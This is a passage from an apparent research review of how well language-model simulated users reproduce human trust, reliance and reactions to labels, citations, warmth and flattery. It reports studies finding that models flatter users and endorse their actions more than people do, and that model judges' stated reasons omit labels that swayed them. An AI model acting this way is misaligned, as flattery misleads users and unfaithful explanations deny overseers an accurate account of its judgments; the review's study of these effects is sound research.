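In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) tested whether models can simulate particular people's reactions to false claims. They used three surveys, totaling 1,571 participants, on public health and climate change in the United States and on pandemic politics in South Korea. Participants said how much they believed claims such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals" and whether they would share them. The models, including GPT-5.1, answered the same questions using a profile of each participant's background, attitudes, media habits and social contacts.

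The simulated answers about belief correlated weakly to moderately with the real ones, at 0.24 to 0.32 when Choi and colleagues averaged the models' answers. For sharing, the correlation ranged from 0.28 on health to 0.02 on Korean politics. The larger problem was that the simulated users' choices followed their beliefs too closely.

| Correlation between believing and sharing | Health | Climate | Politics |
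|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.606 | 0.418 | 0.342 |
| Simulated users | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.749 |

People sometimes share claims they don't believe, for example because a claim is entertaining or expresses their identity, and keep quiet about claims they do believe. The simulated users did both much less. If their reliance on a chatbot follows their trust in it as closely as their sharing followed their beliefs, they will be most misleading about people who distrust a chatbot and use its answers anyway.

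The simulated answers were also far too predictable. A participant's profile explained 7% of the variation in people's belief in the health claims, but 83% of the variation in simulated belief. Attitudes such as political leaning and trust in science accounted for most of this. Information about a participant's social contacts helped predict the human answers but had almost no influence on the simulated ones. The models' written reasoning often mentioned political leaning and trust in science but rarely mentioned social contacts.

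Part of this difference arises because Choi and colleagues averaged several models' answers for each profile before calculating these figures. Averaging removes random variation, which makes answers look more predictable and belief and sharing look more closely related. The human figures come from individual people, whose answers include that variation. Comparing people with one model at a time would probably show smaller gaps, though they may still be large.

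The surveys also contained only false claims, so they can show whether a simulated user believes false claims as often as the person it represents, but not whether it believes true claims as often.

### Good decisions and human decisions

More capable models could make better decisions about reliance without becoming better at simulating people's. Chu and Huang tested the first ability with their 324 scenarios about unreliable partners. In each, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay to check the partner's work or help the partner improve. The rules stated all the costs and probabilities, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step:

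expected cost of an action = its expected cost now + the expected cost of the best choices afterwards

In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a source before using it. The test would reduce later losses by 0.046 on average, so the best choice was to skip it. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the test, but the other six models paid for it. Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios, compared with 56.5% to 81.5% for the other models.

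Chu and Huang had no human participants, so Sol's score is strong evidence that a frontier model can reason well about reliance, but not that it can imitate people. When participants in Jones and colleagues' study were unsure of their own answer, they often followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. A simulated user that handled the same evidence as well as Sol would not make that mistake, so an evaluation that used it would miss the overreliance the evaluation is meant to detect.

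A weaker model does not necessarily behave more like a person, because its mistakes may differ from a person's. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 of the 32 scenarios where checking was not worth the cost at the first step. In some other scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of 42 checks that were worth paying for. An evaluator cannot infer from either pattern how often a person would check a chatbot's answer.

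Giving a model better information also doesn't reliably remove its mistakes. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probability that the partner was reliable. Haiku corrected six of its eight earlier errors but made five new ones. It therefore had trouble partly with choosing what to do, not only with estimating how far to trust the partner.

The same model might still do both jobs, since a model that can work out the best choice may also be able to predict when people won't make it. To test this, researchers could give Chu and Huang's scenarios to people and ask Sol to predict their choices. Sol's score would then depend on how many of people's mistakes it predicted, whereas the original test penalized Sol for each of its own mistakes.

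## Source labels, expertise and citations

Readers who can't check an answer themselves often go by who wrote it or what it cites. Wang and Hu showed that an agent's stated specialty also sways simulated users, but they had no human results on mismatched specialties for comparison. Two studies from 2026 gave both people and models the same texts under different source labels. One concluded that models share people's preference for human authors, and the other that they mostly don't.

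### The same text under two labels

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took health questions with two answers each, one from a health professional and one from GPT-4o. They labelled each answer as human-written or AI-generated, regardless of who wrote it. Forty people read 12 answers each and rated them from 1 to 5 on statements such as "I trust this information". Eight models then rated answers on the same scale.

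People gave an average rating of 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. All eight models also gave higher ratings under the human label, and the difference was statistically significant for most of them.

Who actually wrote an answer affected people's ratings more than the label did. They rated GPT-4o's answers 3.85 on average and the professionals' answers 3.62. Truthful labels narrowed this gap, but GPT-4o's answers still scored higher (3.78 against 3.67).

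A difference of 0.13 points may understate how much the label affected belief. The models' prompt lists 13 statements, some about how clear or readable the answer is, which a label is unlikely to change. If people's scores averaged the same 13 statements and the label affected only four of them, it moved those four by about 0.4 points on average.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 comments on news articles to 505 people in the United States. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as the argument that a custom must be right because it is old. Each participant saw the same label on every comment: human, AI, human with AI assistance, AI with human assistance, or no label. Participants rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5, and three models rated the same comments under the same labels.

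The label hardly affected people's ratings of sound comments, but they rated fallacious comments 3.35 under the human label and 2.53 under the AI label. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels, and Nahar and colleagues concluded that this bias is mainly a human weakness.

| Rating under human label minus rating under AI label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments |
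|---|---|---|
| People | −0.04 | +0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.27 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.21 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.33 | +0.04 |

All three models still gave both kinds of comment higher ratings under the human label. They did the same when Nahar and colleagues asked them to reason step by step or to act as experts in logic, so all 18 comparisons went in the same direction. These comparisons are not independent because they share the same comments, but a test across all the labels and models was also significant. The models' average difference was 0.20 points, larger than the 0.13 that Sun and colleagues found in people, although the two studies measured different things.

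### Why the conclusions differ

Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. Part of the explanation is statistical. Nahar and colleagues made ten comparisons among five labels and applied a stricter significance threshold to account for that. Sun and colleagues compared only two labels, paired each model's two ratings of the same answer, and used more texts. A difference of 0.2 points could therefore be statistically significant in Sun and colleagues' study but not in Nahar and colleagues'.

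The questions also differed. Nahar and colleagues asked the models only about logic, because they considered trust in a commenter a social judgment that means most for people. A careful reader can find a fallacy in the text itself, but the quality of health advice depends on facts outside the text, and the author's identity is some evidence about those facts. A model that used labels sensibly would therefore react to them more in the health task. The label affected people's logic ratings and also their trust in the commenter, which was higher under the human label (3.69 against 2.93). To test this explanation, researchers would have to ask models both kinds of question about the same texts.

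The human label may also have meant something different in each study. According to an appendix to *Label Effects*, participants saw the label "Human Professionals", which implies expertise as well as human authorship. The news comments were labelled only as "written by a human". Some of the effect in the health study could therefore be respect for professionals.

Both studies used the models as judges and didn't ask them to predict people's reactions. The difference between a judge and a simulated reader therefore can't explain why the studies disagree, and both are only indirect evidence about simulated readers.

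More importantly, the human label affected people's ratings most, while the AI label affected the models' most. People rated unlabelled fallacies 2.40, close to their rating under the AI label, and were much more lenient under the human label. Averaged over the three models and both kinds of comment, the AI label lowered the models' ratings by 0.16 points compared with no label, while the human label raised them by only 0.04. When Sun and colleagues replaced the source with a meaningless tag, the models' ratings similarly stayed close to those under the human label.

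Labelling text as human made Nahar and colleagues' participants worse at distinguishing sound comments from fallacious ones. They rated sound comments 1.47 points higher than fallacious ones when there was no label, 1.28 points higher under the AI label, and only 0.42 points higher under the human label. An evaluator who used the simulated users to plan a labelling policy would instead conclude that labelling AI text makes readers stricter and that labelling human text changes little.

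Participants best separated good arguments from bad ones when they saw no label. Asking them which label they preferred would not have revealed this, because 461 of the 505 ranked "no label" last of the five options.

People and models also differed in which fallacies they missed. People were most lenient towards hasty generalisations and false choices between two options, whereas the models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and to tradition. A simulated audience could therefore accept about as many bad arguments as a real audience, but different ones.

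### Attention weights and eye movements

Sun and colleagues also looked for similarities in how people and models process labels. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the label more often when it named a human, and at the answer more often when the label named an AI. They compared these gaze patterns with the attention weights of six open-weight models. Attention weights determine how much information a model takes from each earlier token, or small piece of text, at a given step.

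For each part of the prompt, Sun and colleagues calculated

attention density = total attention to that part ÷ number of tokens in it

The density was higher for the label than for the answer in every model, and the difference was greater under the human label. The paper describes this as consistent with people's eye movements.

Dividing attention by length makes the label look more dominant than it may be. Suppose a label of 10 tokens receives 5% of a model's attention and an answer of 200 tokens receives 50%. The label's density is 0.5% per token, twice the answer's 0.25%, even though the answer received ten times as much attention in total.

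The eye tracker recorded where people looked throughout their reading, whereas the attention weights came from the model's last layer at the moment it gave a rating. By then, earlier layers have spread information from the label and the answer to later tokens, so the model can use either one without attending to it directly. The size of a token's attention weight doesn't show whether that token affected the rating.

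The meaningless tag often drew more attention than either real label, but the models rated answers with the tag about the same as answers labelled as human-written. The extra attention therefore did not come with a distinct level of trust.

Sun and colleagues caution that eye movements and attention weights are not directly comparable, and they suggest removing or moving the label's tokens to see whether the ratings change. That would show how a model uses the label. To show that people and models share a mechanism, researchers would also need to find that similar changes affect both in the same way. For example, they could test whether distracting readers from the label shifts their trust as much as blocking the label shifts the model's.

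### Reasons that leave out the label

An easier way to learn why a simulated reader trusted an answer is to ask it, but its reply may leave out what influenced it. Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models from 2024 and 2025 choose the better of two texts and briefly explain their choice. They used 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. Each pair appeared twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and the researchers measured

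shift = P(first text chosen | first labelled human, second AI) − P(first text chosen | first labelled AI, second human)

A judge that ignored the labels would have a shift of zero. The six models' shifts ranged from 6 to 21 points for the explanations and from 7 to 45 points for the stories, always in favour of the human label. A shift of 6 points is a net change of six verdicts in 100, so each of the smallest results is weak evidence on its own. At most 2% of any model's reasons mentioned the label.

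Expertise had a larger effect. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier study of two models, compared labels with "unknown source" on the Reddit explanations. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 7 points when the label named a human author and by 18 points when it named a human expert. None of the stated reasons in that study mentioned a label.

Models sometimes mention labels, but not reliably when the labels matter. In the results for Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, whether the model mentioned a label was only loosely related to whether the label mattered.

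| Qwen3-235B as judge | Shift in verdicts | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI author, explanations | 7 points | 2% |
| Human or AI author, stories | 25 points | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author, explanations | 51 points | 76% |
| Educated or uneducated author, stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Black or white author, explanations | 3 points | 46% |

Education influenced the model's verdicts on stories more than its verdicts on explanations, but the model mentioned education far less often when judging stories. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half of the reasons it gave for its verdicts on explanations, although ethnicity made almost no difference to those verdicts.

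The prompt may have encouraged these omissions. Its instructions were to consider correctness and clarity and to explain why the chosen text was better, which calls for reasons about the text. Asking what had influenced the verdict might produce more mentions of the label. Stated reasons also aren't always misleading. In Choi and colleagues' simulation, the attitudes that the models often mentioned largely shaped their answers.

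A label saying that a medical answer came from a specialist may persuade simulated readers even if none of them mentions it when interviewed. A better test than interviewing them is to show the same answer with and without the label, in separate conversations, and compare how often they accept it. Their explanations can suggest which cues to test, but the comparison is needed to establish whether a cue had an effect. Even a faithful explanation would only show why the model reacted as it did, so finding out why people trust the answer requires the same comparison with human readers.

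### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A citation is a more useful cue than a label because readers can follow it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both an explanation and sources.

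| Share of participants who gave Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Participants accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources. The differences in the other rows are negative because the study used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

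Which version is best depends on how often the system is right. Compared with sources alone, adding an explanation gained 6.5 points of acceptance on right answers but also added 8.7 points of overreliance on wrong ones. If these rates held for a system that is right with probability p, the two effects would balance when

p × 6.5 = (1 − p) × 8.7

which gives p ≈ 0.57. Below that, people choose better with sources alone, and above it they choose better with both. With a system that is right 90% of the time, about 74% of choices would be correct with both and 69% with sources alone. A simulation would therefore have to get both acceptance rates about right to recommend the better version.

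When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with it by 10 points but raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Sources also raised ratings of how well Theta had justified its answer, from 2.81 to 3.90. Some of the extra confidence may have come from people who opened a source and found the mistake. A simulated user that relied more on answers it rated more highly would wrongly predict that sources increase overreliance.

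Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, participants who had clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway.

These habits are hard to reproduce in a simulation. A simulated reader that sees only the links can't find a mistake by reading the pages, and one given the full pages in its prompt has in effect opened every source, which almost no one does. Researchers could make the simulation more realistic by letting the reader decide whether to open a link and checking that it does so about as often as people, who clicked in 26% of cases. The simulated readers would also have to differ, with many who never click and a few who always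 do.

Some of Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants accepted 70% of these self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain some of the difference. A capable model would probably detect such contradictions every time, and a simulated reader built on it would then reject answers that people accepted 70% of the time.

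### Citations that don't support the claim

All of Theta's sources were real, and they mostly gave accurate information. The sources AI systems give in everyday use are often worse. Kim and colleagues cite a human evaluation of popular AI search engines that found many unsupported statements and inaccurate citations, as well as a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical sources. They warn that poor sources could make an answer look more trustworthy than it is, but their experiment did not test this.

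Their data on clicking make the warning plausible. Participants opened no source in 914 of the 1,232 cases where Theta provided them. In those cases, they would have had little way to tell a good link from a relevant-looking one to a page that didn't support the answer. Users can't check many chatbot answers even by following a link, since the assistants in Biswas and Lin's records often appealed to an authority without giving a web address.

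An experiment could separate the appearance of a citation from its content by pairing right and wrong answers with sources that do or don't support them. People who respond only to the appearance will accept a wrong answer equally often whether or not the source supports it, while people who read the sources will accept it less often when the source contradicts it. Kim and colleagues had no simulated participants, but an evaluator could run the same four combinations on simulated readers. Knowledge leakage would be a particular problem here because it would look like careful checking of the source.

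### Competence, benevolence and integrity

Authority cues work partly by suggesting what kind of person or system is behind an answer. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared how 1,000 people and five models respond to descriptions of a person's competence, benevolence (whether they mean well) and integrity (whether they act on sound principles). A widely used psychological theory treats these as the three components of trustworthiness. In five scenarios, participants rated a manager or decided how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to a charity's founder, how many days to travel with a guide, or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter.

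People and models both distinguished the high descriptions from the low ones, but the models did so much more sharply. The table shows the difference in ratings of the manager.

| Rating after a high description minus rating after a low one | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.58 | 1.57 |
| Benevolence | 3.29 | 1.49 |
| Integrity | 3.22 | 1.28 |

The models' decisions also usually followed these traits more closely than people's did. In the babysitter scenario, competence correlated with the number of hours at 0.48 for people and between 0.60 and 0.86 for the models. People's donations were almost unrelated to any of the three traits, while most of the models gave more to founders they rated highly. In the manager scenario, however, competence correlated with trust more strongly in people (0.68) than in any model (0.45 to 0.64).

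Some of the models' consistency comes from the method. Lerman and Dover ran each model many times on each description, while the human answers came from different people with different incomes, children and views on charity. Even a model that imitated one of those people very well would give less varied answers than the whole group.

People who considered someone competent also tended to consider them kind and honest, which psychologists call a halo effect. The models kept the three traits more separate. If the same holds for trust in AI systems, telling people that a chatbot has expert medical knowledge may also make them think it is honest about its mistakes, while a simulated reader would mainly rate the chatbot as more competent. Lerman and Dover studied trust in people, so this remains to be tested.

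Models can also react more strongly than people to things that should make no difference. In the loan scenario, most models lent men about $5,000 more than women, while demographic effects were weaker and less consistent among people. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024), people and models rated the credibility of web pages about COVID treatments. Adding a more glaring piece of misinformation could make other misinformation seem more credible by comparison to both groups, but this happened across more topics and conditions in the models.

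Models exaggerated some human reactions and understated others. They reacted about twice as strongly as people to descriptions of a manager's character, but labeling fallacious comments as human rather than AI raised their ratings only about a sixth as much as it raised people's. Halving every simulated effect to correct for exaggeration would therefore increase the error for fallacious comments.

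## Tone, warmth and flattery in conversation

A greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" gives even less information about an answer than a source label does. In one REL-A.I. experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether greetings affect reliance anyway. Fifty people played the trivia game with two agents that used the same mix of confident, moderate and hedged phrases, but one opened half of its answers with a greeting.

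| Change compared with the agent that gave no greetings | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2% | +7.3% | +2.9% |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8% | +15.3% | +2.5% |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8% | +10.4% | +1.1% |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5% | +2.8% | +0.1% |
| An offer to assist | +12.7% | +4.8% | +1.7% |
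| Average | +33.2% | +8.1% | +1.7% |

Greetings made the agent seem 33% warmer on average but raised reliance by only 1.7%. Warmth also poorly predicted which greetings raised reliance most. The offer to assist added the least warmth, yet two of the warmer greetings raised reliance less.

Even the 1.7% is uncertain, because with 50 people and 30 answers per agent, the standard error of the difference in reliance is nearly 2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues mark the change as statistically significant, but they may have tested resampled averages, as they seem to have done for the confident and hesitant agents. If so, the test overstates the evidence.

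The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, with people relying 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. Zhou and colleagues grouped participants by how much more competent they found the greeting agent than the other one, and reliance differed by about 30% between groups, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of greetings. Participants rated the agents after the game, and those who had relied on the greeting agent more may have called it competent for that reason. A general liking for chatty software could also have raised both perceived competence and reliance. The correlation between the two was 0.96, but this was across group averages, which hide most of the variation between individuals.

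A simulated reader could therefore match people's ratings of an agent and still fail to predict their reliance on it. If it rated the greeting agent 33% warmer, as people did, and therefore relied on it 33% more, it would overstate the effect on reliance about twentyfold.

### Warmth when people can see the answer

REL-A.I. hides the agent's answers, so it can't show whether warmth makes people accept more wrong answers in particular. *The Decision to Verify* can test this because its 199 participants saw a chatbot answer six multiple-choice questions, half of them incorrectly. Each participant used either a warm or a neutral chatbot and was free to check other sources, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

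Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on prior attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Some always checked and others never did. Consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but searching the web did not.

Averaging over all answers can hide the effect of warmth on trust. Suppose warmth makes people accept 10 percentage points more of a chatbot's wrong answers and has no effect on right ones. Overall acceptance rises by 5 points if half the answers are wrong, but by only 1 point if a tenth are. An evaluator comparing warm and neutral versions of an accurate assistant could easily miss a 1-point rise, whether the users were simulated or real.

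### Trusted advice, unchanged donations

People's ratings can also fail to match their behaviour when they hold a whole conversation and have real money at stake. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. Those with an adviser were told whether it was a person or a model, but about a third of those advised by a person didn't believe it.

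Participants rated the model 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers and found its advice more convincing by almost as much. But they gave similar amounts on average: £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. The differences between these amounts were not statistically significant.

The model group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly £10 less to £1 more. The advice may still have had an effect, but the interval rules out a large increase in donations. The result also shows that an adviser can get far higher trust ratings without a matching change in behaviour. The experiment can't show whether anyone's reliance was well placed, because there is no right amount to give.

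Donations barely differed, perhaps because the model and the human advisers suggested similar amounts, £36.70 and £35.90 on average. The model suggested an amount more often, in 64% of its conversations compared with 33% for the human advisers. It also seldom opposed what participants already wanted to do, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

Maier and colleagues also asked the model to make the decision without a conversation. It gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, both as a participant and as an adviser. An evaluator who had used it as a simulated participant would have overestimated donations by more than £60. The evaluator also could not have detected advice that made people more generous, because these simulated participants already gave everything. As an adviser in live conversations, the same model suggested less than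 half of the £97, so its answer to a single question poorly predicted how it would behave with a user.

### Flattery

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models giving advice endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about someone else's dispute and a reply from either a flattering or a more critical AI, then answered as if they were that person. In the other, participants discussed a past conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either flattering or more critical.

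| Effect of flattery, on 7-point scales | Someone else's dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers about 9% higher for quality and were more willing to use it again. But it also left them more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. A simulated user that reproduced only their ratings would favor the flattering version.

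In the first experiment, people did the job of a simulated reader, reacting on behalf of someone described in a text. The effects of flattery were two to three times as large as among people discussing their own conflicts. The disputes also differed, because Cheng and colleagues chose ones for the first experiment in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Still, a language model that perfectly imitated the participants in the first experiment could greatly overestimate how flattery affects people with a real conflict.

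Willingness to apologise is only an intention, and the donation study gives reason not to assume that behaviour follows. The two studies also made different comparisons, so their results don't contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a less flattering one, while Maier and colleagues compared an AI with a human adviser and with no advice.

Flattery can lower trust. In Sun and Wang's experiment with human participants, a model that adapted its opinions to the user's gained trust if its tone was neutral but lost trust if it also complimented the user, because it then seemed less authentic. A simulated user that simply trusts a model more for agreeing would miss this effect.

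*When AI Flatters Too Much* (Hu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reused Sun and Wang's prompts with 128 simulated young adults. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, played both the assistant and the users. The simulated users rated the flattering assistant's trustworthiness at 6.02 out of 7 and the neutral assistant's at 5.80. They rated their own trust at 4.43 for the flattering assistant and 4.22 for the neutral one. Only the difference in trustworthiness was statistically significant, but the two differences are almost the same size, so they give little reason to think that flattery affected trustworthiness and trust differently.

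It is also unclear how much flattery the simulated users noticed. They found the flattering assistant more validating, but not significantly more inclined to agree with them or less inclined to challenge them. Hu presents the study as exploratory and recommends repeating it with people. Until that is done, we can't tell from the results whether young adults would react the same way.

Some effects of flattery may take longer to appear than any of these conversations lasted. In one of the five human studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while a comparison group used no AI. The effect in the title is on how people feel about talking to other people, and a simulated user that exists for only one conversation has no other relationships that could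 change.

### Simulated customers

Simulated users who hold conversations have to decide what to say as well as how to react. The largest comparison with people is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, which used the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues, a largely different team from the one behind REL-A.I., scored each of the 31 simulators from 0 to 100 by averaging six comparisons with the 451 human participants. Four concerned how the customers behaved, one how often the agent succeeded, and one how the customers rated it. For each type of behaviour, the score was

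similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is how often the simulator showed the behaviour and H is how often people did. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48.

Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people do every task, then compared the groups with one another to get a human replication baseline, which averaged 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0. It was much weaker on communication style, scoring 45.1 compared with 87.4 for people.

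The simulated customers were generally too easy to serve. They wrote long, polite messages, gave the agent everything it needed at once and seldom complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A real customer might write, "This is ridiculous", where a simulated one politely offers an email address. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

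Simulated feedback was also too positive about the experience. GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated the same conversations on scales with three to five options. GPT-5.1's average rating was 1.11 points higher than the participants' for how human the agent seemed and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again. But its average was 0.15 points lower for whether the agent had completed the task, so subtracting the same amount from all its ratings wouldn't correct them.

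More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, and telling a simulator about its faults didn't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks with a persona based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the same benchmark's shopping tasks. Before that, they ran GPT-4o as the agent on all the shopping tasks with four different simulators. It succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An evaluator who changed simulators between two tests could mistake the 9-point difference for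 an improvement in the agent.

To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues sorted the 18 tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated

average gap = Σᵢ wᵢ × |success with people at level i − success with simulated customers at level i|

where wᵢ is the share of human attempts at level i. The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success with people | Average gap |
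|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| US, African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |

The simulation fitted speakers of African American and Indian English worst, but each group had only about 40 people, who did four tasks each. With about 27 attempts at each level, chance alone would produce an average gap of 7 or 8 points even if the simulation were perfect, so the differences between the countries are uncertain. The difference within the United States is better supported because it also appears when all age groups are combined, with a gap of 20.3 points for speakers of African American English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

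Part of the gap comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer and put tasks that failed every time at the hardest level. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some of the hardest tasks would therefore have succeeded with the same simulated customer if they had been run more times, so the 31% success rate with people on these tasks is less surprising than it looks. This can't explain why tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39% of the time with people.

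Simulated customers also gave a misleading picture of why tasks failed. Seshadri and colleagues sampled 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with real customers. Most failures with real customers came from the customer's side, for example because someone misunderstood the instructions or followed only some of them. A developer who relied on the simulation would work on the agent's mistakes and neglect how well it handles mistakes by customers.

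### From customer service to trust

Neither study measured trust or reliance. *Lost in Simulation* measured task success, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* measured task success and satisfaction. Even these two measures differed, since people thought 71% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures had succeeded. Some of the findings probably apply to trust, but others don't.

The warning about changing simulators carries over because it isn't specific to shopping, and Huang found similarly large differences between models in how often simulated users push back. Inflated ratings probably carry over too, because many trust questionnaires measure something close to willingness to use an agent again. If simulated users say they would use almost any agent again, it would be hard to tell which agents people trust.

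The poorer fit for some groups is a reason to check trust results separately for each group, but it doesn't show which way the error would go. The agent may have served some participants worse because it misread how they wrote. That could lower their trust in it, but it is weak evidence of how they would judge a fluent, wrong answer.

The same model could be too agreeable as a customer and too sceptical as a reader, so these easy customers don't show that simulated readers accept too many wrong answers. A simulated customer is told what it wants and only has to obtain it. A reader has to judge a claim without knowing whether it is true, and knowledge leakage interferes with that judgement. GPT-6 Luna, for example, pushed back against wrong answers far more often than Huang's real users did.

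### Simulators built from real conversations

If simulated users are unrealistic because models learn to behave like assistants, examples of real users should help make them more realistic. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations for *ConvApparel*, in which 897 people shopped for clothes with an AI. Participants didn't know that some of their requests went to a deliberately bad agent, which misread keywords and strayed off topic. After each task, they reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn.

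The researchers built three simulated shoppers. One had only written instructions, such as to leave if it became too annoyed. Another also saw the three most similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was a model they had trained on human conversations. In the most demanding test, the last two had examples only of conversations with the good agent, and all three then talked to the bad one.

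The two simulated shoppers based on human data became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The one with only instructions stayed polite and patient, according to *ConvApparel*, a blog post about the same research (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). This is the best evidence here that simulated users can react realistically to something new rather than just copy the conversations they have seen. Evaluators need simulated users that can do this when they test a redesigned assistant, but this experiment covered only one kind of bad agent.

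None of the simulated shoppers could pass for a person. A model trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones was right 99% of the time, and a much simpler program that used only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. This failure matters less for reliance than it may seem, because a simulated shopper can have a recognisable style and still reject bad advice as often as people do. Realism in language and in reactions should therefore be tested separately.

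*ConvApparel* also shows that a transcript reveals little about how satisfied the user was. A model judge's estimates of satisfaction had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with what shoppers themselves reported. Human observers' estimates had a similar correlation with the shoppers' reports, 0.16, but a much higher one with the judge's estimates, 0.58. Agreement between a model and human annotators is therefore weak evidence that either can accurately estimate how much a user trusted an assistant. The judge also exaggerated the difference in satisfaction between the good and bad agents. Meshi and colleagues used the judge to measure the simulated shoppers' frustration, so their results concern expressed frustration, which may differ from what real shoppers feel.

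*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) built profiles of 7,275 people from their conversations in WildChat. Each profile combines instructions about how the person writes, such as to use "hmm" when hesitating, with examples, because instructions alone tend to produce caricatures. A simulator told to be an upset customer, for instance, may add stage directions for sniffling, which a real customer wouldn't type.

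A model judge compared simulated and real conversations on five aspects, and the profiles raised the share that matched from 24% to 45%. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. On the other four aspects, which concern how people communicate, the average rose from about 7% to 33%. That is a large improvement, but two-thirds of the comparisons on those four aspects still failed with profiles, and GPT-4o played the user, the agent and the judge.

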